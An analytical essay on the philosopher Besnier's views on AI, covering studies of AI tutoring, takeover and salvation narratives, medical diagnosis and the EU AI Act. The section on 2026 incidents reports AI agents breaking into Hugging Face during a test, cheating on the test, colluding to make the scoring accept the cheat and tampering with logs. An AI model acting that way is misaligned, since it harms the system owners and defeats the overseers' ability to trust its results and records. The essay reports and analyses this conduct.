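Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how pupils performed after they lost access to AI. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed as a tutor, or only their usual materials. The tutor gave hints that teachers had helped to prepare and did not give the answer. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127%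 higher. All the pupils then sat an exam without help. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI.

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot got the answers and learned less, roughly as Besnier would have predicted. The tutor is harder for him to explain. He told La Vie that machines oblige us to react, as if this were true of any machine, but the pupils who used the tutor dealt with a machine just as much and their exam results did not suffer. However, a mathematics exam is a narrow test, and someone can pass one without much inner dialogue.

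### Alombert's alternative

Alombert, a younger French philosopher of technology, shares much of Besnier's diagnosis but blames the companies that own the technology and the way they make money from it. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), she argues that chatbots take over expression as writing once took over memory, and that their calculations remove the unusual phrases by which a culture renews itself. Lemoine, one of her two interviewers in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), uses the word "désymbolisation" to describe Alombert's book, but Alombert herself speaks of automating the symbolic, as when one AI writes a prompt for another and nobody interprets anything along the way. Besnier says that digital culture as such is desymbolising, whereas Alombert thinks that human intelligence has depended on tools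 since the first cut flints. She wants algorithms to help people judge and deliberate together, as on Wikipedia or Tournesol, a platform that recommends videos based on citizens' ratings. In schools, she would give marks for what is singular and collective in pupils' work, and would have them learn to write with a pencil before they write prompts. The Turkish experiment supports her view over Besnier's, because the same model did harm in one design and not in the other. But the harmless tutor ran on a commercial model from OpenAI, the kind of company whose business she considers toxic, so a better design may sometimes be enough without a different owner.

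## Why does he reject both the promise of salvation and the fear of a takeover?

Besnier thinks both stories keep people from deciding what to do about AI. In the La Croix op-ed, he and his colleagues complain that public debate keeps returning to machines taking control or AI saving humanity, while large sums go into a race to build the largest model and less spectacular dangers get little attention. They would like to keep science fiction myths out of the debate.

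The harms that worry them are mostly ordinary. Algorithms influence who gets medical care, a job, a place at school or a loan, and how courts treat people. The three consider such systems unreliable whenever they have to predict what a person will do, and expect them to make errors and discriminate systematically. Recommendation algorithms keep people online and buying. The op-ed traces this commercial use back to finance, where computers trade shares by the microsecond so that investors can always find a buyer or seller. The three think this encourages investors to look only at the short term, and that algorithms have since spread the expectation that things be available immediately to the rest of life, even to love, through apps that find someone nearby.

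They also list pollution, which they call massive, though they admit that AI is not yet the most polluting part of the digital world and that its pollution is still poorly measured. They argue that AI needs data, data needs sensors, and making equipment causes most of digital technology's pollution. Training the models also takes a lot of electricity and water. They ask for benefits to be weighed against risks before anyone deploys an AI system, and for a political debate worthy of the stakes.

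### Salvation is not progress

In his 2023 talk, Besnier rejected the promise of salvation on philosophical grounds. He says that progress is continuous and preserves humanity's chances, whereas transhumanists, who like to present themselves as its champions, are waiting for a break. Someone who looks to a self-aware AI for salvation is not working for progress, so he denies that transhumanists are heirs of the Enlightenment. They hope to get rid of birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death, which to him amounts to getting rid of the human being. People who refuse that future would have to accept being finite and vulnerable.

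This argument works against the whole programme but not against any single part of it. Anaesthetics and antibiotics have removed a great deal of suffering and illness, and the people who benefit from them are as human as their ancestors. Besnier would need to say when relieving suffering and illness becomes abolishing them.

In the 2019 interview with DirectIndustry e-magazine, he described the kind of progress he believes in. Following the palaeoanthropologists, he said that humans have always advanced through tools and words together. In his view, technology is catastrophic without language, and having only language leads to stagnation. He thought that technology was now developing without discussion, politics or consultation, which explains why the op-ed ends by asking for a debate. People who expect a takeover or salvation have little reason to discuss what they want, because in both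 stories the machines decide the outcome.

### What the fear is about

Asked at the start of the interview what people essentially fear about AI, Besnier answered that they fear losing control to a technology that governs their behaviour and thoughts. He cited a famous appeal by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky, which he said was entitled "AI can kill the human race". He took it as a warning that humanity could die because AI leads people to dehumanise themselves, which is a version of the claim that people come to resemble their machines.

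He seems to have merged several documents. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published two well-known open letters in 2015, both signed by Hawking and Musk. The January letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The July letter, which Chomsky also signed, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Gates signed neither, though he said in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence. The title Besnier gives resembles Hawking's remark to the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

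Hawking meant that machines would improve themselves faster than biological evolution could follow, and the July letter was about weapons. None of these people was warning that we might dehumanise ourselves. That is Besnier's fear, which he substituted for theirs. He may prefer it, but he can't cite them in support of it.

When the interviewer asked whether the warning was exaggerated, he turned to jobs. He said that, according to the OECD, only 13% of human activities will resist automation. He seems to have inverted the figure, since the OECD's best-known estimate, from 2018, was that about 14% of jobs were highly automatable. His example of industrialists losing control is also unreliable. He said that robot traders caused the 2008 financial crisis, but it grew out of bad mortgages and the securities that banks had built on them. The "flash crash" of May 2010 would have been a better example.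 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while trading programs sold to one another faster than anyone could follow.

The interviewer also asked whether he thought the Singularity was likely. He replied by talking about genetic engineering and the prospect of a new species, and never said whether he thought an AI would become aware of itself.

### Losing the controls

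A year before the op-ed, Besnier had taken the loss of control more seriously. At the Institut Diderot, the doctor who had asked him about hip prostheses also asked who would make the parts for augmented people. Besnier granted that it sounds like common sense to say engineers will always have to make the machines, and that the idea of machines supplanting us would then be a fantasy. He answered this argument with "Perhaps" and then talked about drones.

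He sometimes works with researchers at the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, on the augmented soldier. He said that seven or eight years earlier, everyone there had assumed that a drone was a remote-controlled machine with a soldier behind it, but that some drones now acted on their own initiative. He anticipated the objection that somebody had written the program a drone uses to decide whether to launch a missile. He still thought that people increasingly felt they were losing control, which he said already demoralised some soldiers. He added that machines capable of making machines were not completely implausible.

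He had laid the basis for this in the talk itself, using an idea from Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the philosopher who founded CREA, Besnier's laboratory for many years. Descartes wanted knowledge to make people masters of nature. An engineer in that tradition knows what he wants, works out what will cause it, and regards a surprise as a mistake. Dupuy thinks that engineers now follow a principle of non-mastery. They set up a process complex enough to produce something they did not foresee, and they count the surprise as success. The sorcerer's apprentice loses control of his broom through incompetence, but Dupuy's engineer gives up control as part of his work.

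Dupuy was writing about nanotechnology in the 2000s, but his description fits AI quite well. Developers choose the data, the size of a network and the results they will reward, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model answers, and they often discover what it can do by trying it. Besnier accepts Dupuy's description but dislikes this non-mastery, which he fears serves as an alibi for a "soft religiosity" among people who have lost confidence in human beings.

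It is unclear why Besnier, who said all this in May 2023, signed a text in May 2024 that treats the takeover as a distraction. His co-authors may have supplied the dismissive tone, but he already thought in 2019 that the danger lies in what people become. He may have changed his mind within the year, though nothing he is known to have said explains why.

The most likely explanation is that he uses "control" in two senses. A machine can take control by pursuing its own aims against people's wishes, but people can also lose control when they stop deciding and only react to what a machine has produced. In 2019 he described traders in the second situation, and said that companies encourage "functional stupidity" by asking employees to be responsive and to set aside what they know. An officer whose drone chooses the moment to fire has lost control in this way, even if the drone has no aims of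 its own. On this reading, he dismisses the idea of machines seizing power in the op-ed but allows that people may give up control.

It does not fit everything he said. Machines that make machines would need people less and less, whatever people did, which is much closer to the takeover story he wants to confine to films. The two kinds of loss can also have the same result, since an unsupervised system can do great damage without seeking power.

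### Do frightening stories distract people?

The complaint about distraction was already common when the op-ed appeared. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The complaint is right only if worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The second began on 21 May 2024, a week after the op-ed. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they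 would be.

In the first and third studies, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms. In the second study, readers of the frightening headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as Besnier would expect. But that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that the debate should not be "either-or".

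This counts against the op-ed's claim for ordinary readers. But Besnier and his colleagues were also thinking of investment and politics, and a questionnaire answered just after reading five headlines cannot show how a parliament uses its time or where the money goes. The participants were American and British. Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether fear distracts people, but not whether promises do. A government that expects AI to fix its hospitals' problems might well neglect the risks.

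Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. This supports the op-ed's choice of subjects. It also makes it less plausible that warnings about extinction distract people from other problems, since those warnings don't hold their attention.

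### The incidents of 2026

The op-ed assumes that present harms and machines out of control are separate subjects, but in July 2026 AI agents harmed a company by doing something nobody had told them to do. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs.

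This was still far from a takeover. Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, define autonomy as the capacity to set one's own goals and actions and to order them to reach those goals. The agents were trying to do well on a test that people had given them, but they chose the steps themselves, including tampering with logs, which their developers would have forbidden. By this definition they had some autonomy, more than a drone that only chooses when to fire.

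How much outsiders can tell about such risks depends on what a company shows them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's account of the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions. They had only the company's internal report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their organisation, METR, had far more of the company's data when it examined automated research, in which AI builds better AI. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. That finding gives more support to Besnier's cautious 2023 remark about machines that make machines than to the op-ed's wish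 to leave such things to the cinema.

Besnier could answer that the companies' race is to blame, and the op-ed does condemn the race. Dupuy's idea also helps him, because training had produced conduct that nobody wrote. But these engineers were not hoping for this surprise. Dupuy's principle explains why people are pleased when a model finds an unexpected proof, but not why they are alarmed when it finds an unexpected way into someone else's computers. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced them, which is the Cartesian search for causes that Besnier thinks engineers have abandoned.

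### Medicine

In 2019 Besnier used medicine to explain how AI might overtake human beings. He contrasted an old-fashioned doctor, who listens to the patient, orders tests and looks for the cause of the symptoms, with a new medicine based on sensors. The sensors record how the organs are working, and computers correlate the readings with those of many other patients. The doctor comes to depend on these machines, which produce a diagnosis without anyone identifying a cause.

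Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, fits neither half of this contrast. It is built on AI models, but it requests more information about the case, orders tests and updates its diagnosis as results come in, much as the old-fashioned doctor does. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

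The cases were simulated, and the physicians worked without the specialists a hospital would call in, so the figures do not show that patients would do better. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the op-ed's claim that society is mistaken to believe AI could save us from many ills, since a system that diagnoses this well could save people from quite a few. Microsoft announced the result under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the kind of language Besnier distrusts. But better diagnosis falls far short of ending illness, and he has never objected to treating the sick.

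His worry about dependence, on the other hand, becomes more serious when the machine works well. If a doctor disagrees with a system that is right twice as often as she is, she would usually be wise to defer to it, and after a few years she may no longer be able to tell when she shouldn't. She would have lost control without being stupid or lazy, and her patients might be better off. Besnier tends to describe people who surrender to machines as simplified or discouraged, and he doesn't account for those who do so for good reasons.

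Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at a Boston hospital and compare its assessments with those of doctors. This is roughly the weighing of benefits and risks that the op-ed asks for, and it is feasible because diagnosis is a specific task that doctors can check. A general chatbot is harder to evaluate this way, since the same program writes cover letters, comforts lonely people and helps with homework. The op-ed does not say who would weigh the benefits and risks.

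### The European law

The op-ed, published as the European Union's AI Act was completing its passage, states that the law will ban automatic emotion analysis at work. This is correct, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. The ban also covers schools and universities and has applied since 2 February 2025.

The three signatories also regret that the law requires no conformity check before companies deploy systems that affect people's access to health, work, education, justice or credit. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the Act classes many such systems as high-risk and requires providers to assess their conformity before putting them on the market. But for hiring, education, credit and justice, providers do the assessment themselves, without outside confirmation. If the signatories meant an independent check, they were largely right. Public bodies, and banks that score borrowers,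 must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This partly meets the op-ed's demand, though the assessment covers only the risks and not the benefits.

They expected the law to be really effective only for AI in products that authorities already inspect, such as toys, medical devices and vehicles. This holds for toys and medical devices, which outside inspectors often check. Vehicles are an odd example, because most of the Act does not apply to them directly and leaves them to transport legislation.

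The op-ed says that the law takes no account of the environment, which is a slight exaggeration. The law requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document how much energy a model consumes, and it encourages voluntary codes on sustainability. But it does not limit consumption. The complaint is still relevant, since EconoTimes reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use nearly twice as much electricity by 2030.

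The bans, and the duties on general-purpose models, began to apply before 2026. The high-risk rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Such a delay would prolong the situation the op-ed complained of, in the same fields it named.

### How others place him

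Besnier is difficult to classify because he rejects both stories, and other French writers have classified him differently. Labourdette (2026), in *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, sorts the French debate into families. He puts Alombert among the political critics of technology and Besnier among the "continuists", who think digital technology extends processes already at work in living things and marks no break between them and humans. Labourdette relies on Besnier's *Demain les posthumains*, and praises him for examining posthuman utopias without yielding to fascination or rejection.

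The praise is fair, but the group is an odd fit for Besnier's recent work. The op-ed he signed states that artificial intelligence is nothing like human intelligence, and his distinction between sign and signal is supposed to mark a break. Judging by those texts, he belongs with Alombert. Labourdette is closer to him than the classification suggests, because he too complains that the debate swings between catastrophe and naive enthusiasm.

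In an interview in Dufayet (2025), *Entretien avec Ariel Kyrou (janvier 2025)*, the journalist and essayist Ariel Kyrou says that the posthumans in Besnier's 2009 book represent a possible human evolution that escapes humanism altogether. He contrasts this book with the one Besnier wrote with Alexandre, whom Kyrou describes as rather transhumanist. The contrast helps readers avoid attributing Alexandre's views to Besnier, but exploring an escape from humanism doesn't mean Besnier wants one. In 2023, he answered "certainly not" to the question of whether the posthuman future was desirable.

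Kyrou was in the audience that day and objected when Besnier mentioned ecological thinkers such as Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers alongside the transhumanists, as people who want to be done with the human being as we know it. Kyrou said that these ecologists respect limits and value the body, while transhumanists want to abolish limits and leave the body behind. Besnier agreed that it would be a mistake to confuse the two movements but maintained that they were related. Comte-Sponville, who partly agreed with each man, called what the movements share antihumanism, and in his foreword to the talk he claims Besnier as an ally in a "humanism of finitude", which asks people to live well within their limits. Of the three labels, this one fits Besnier best, and it covers his objections both to being saved and to being replaced.
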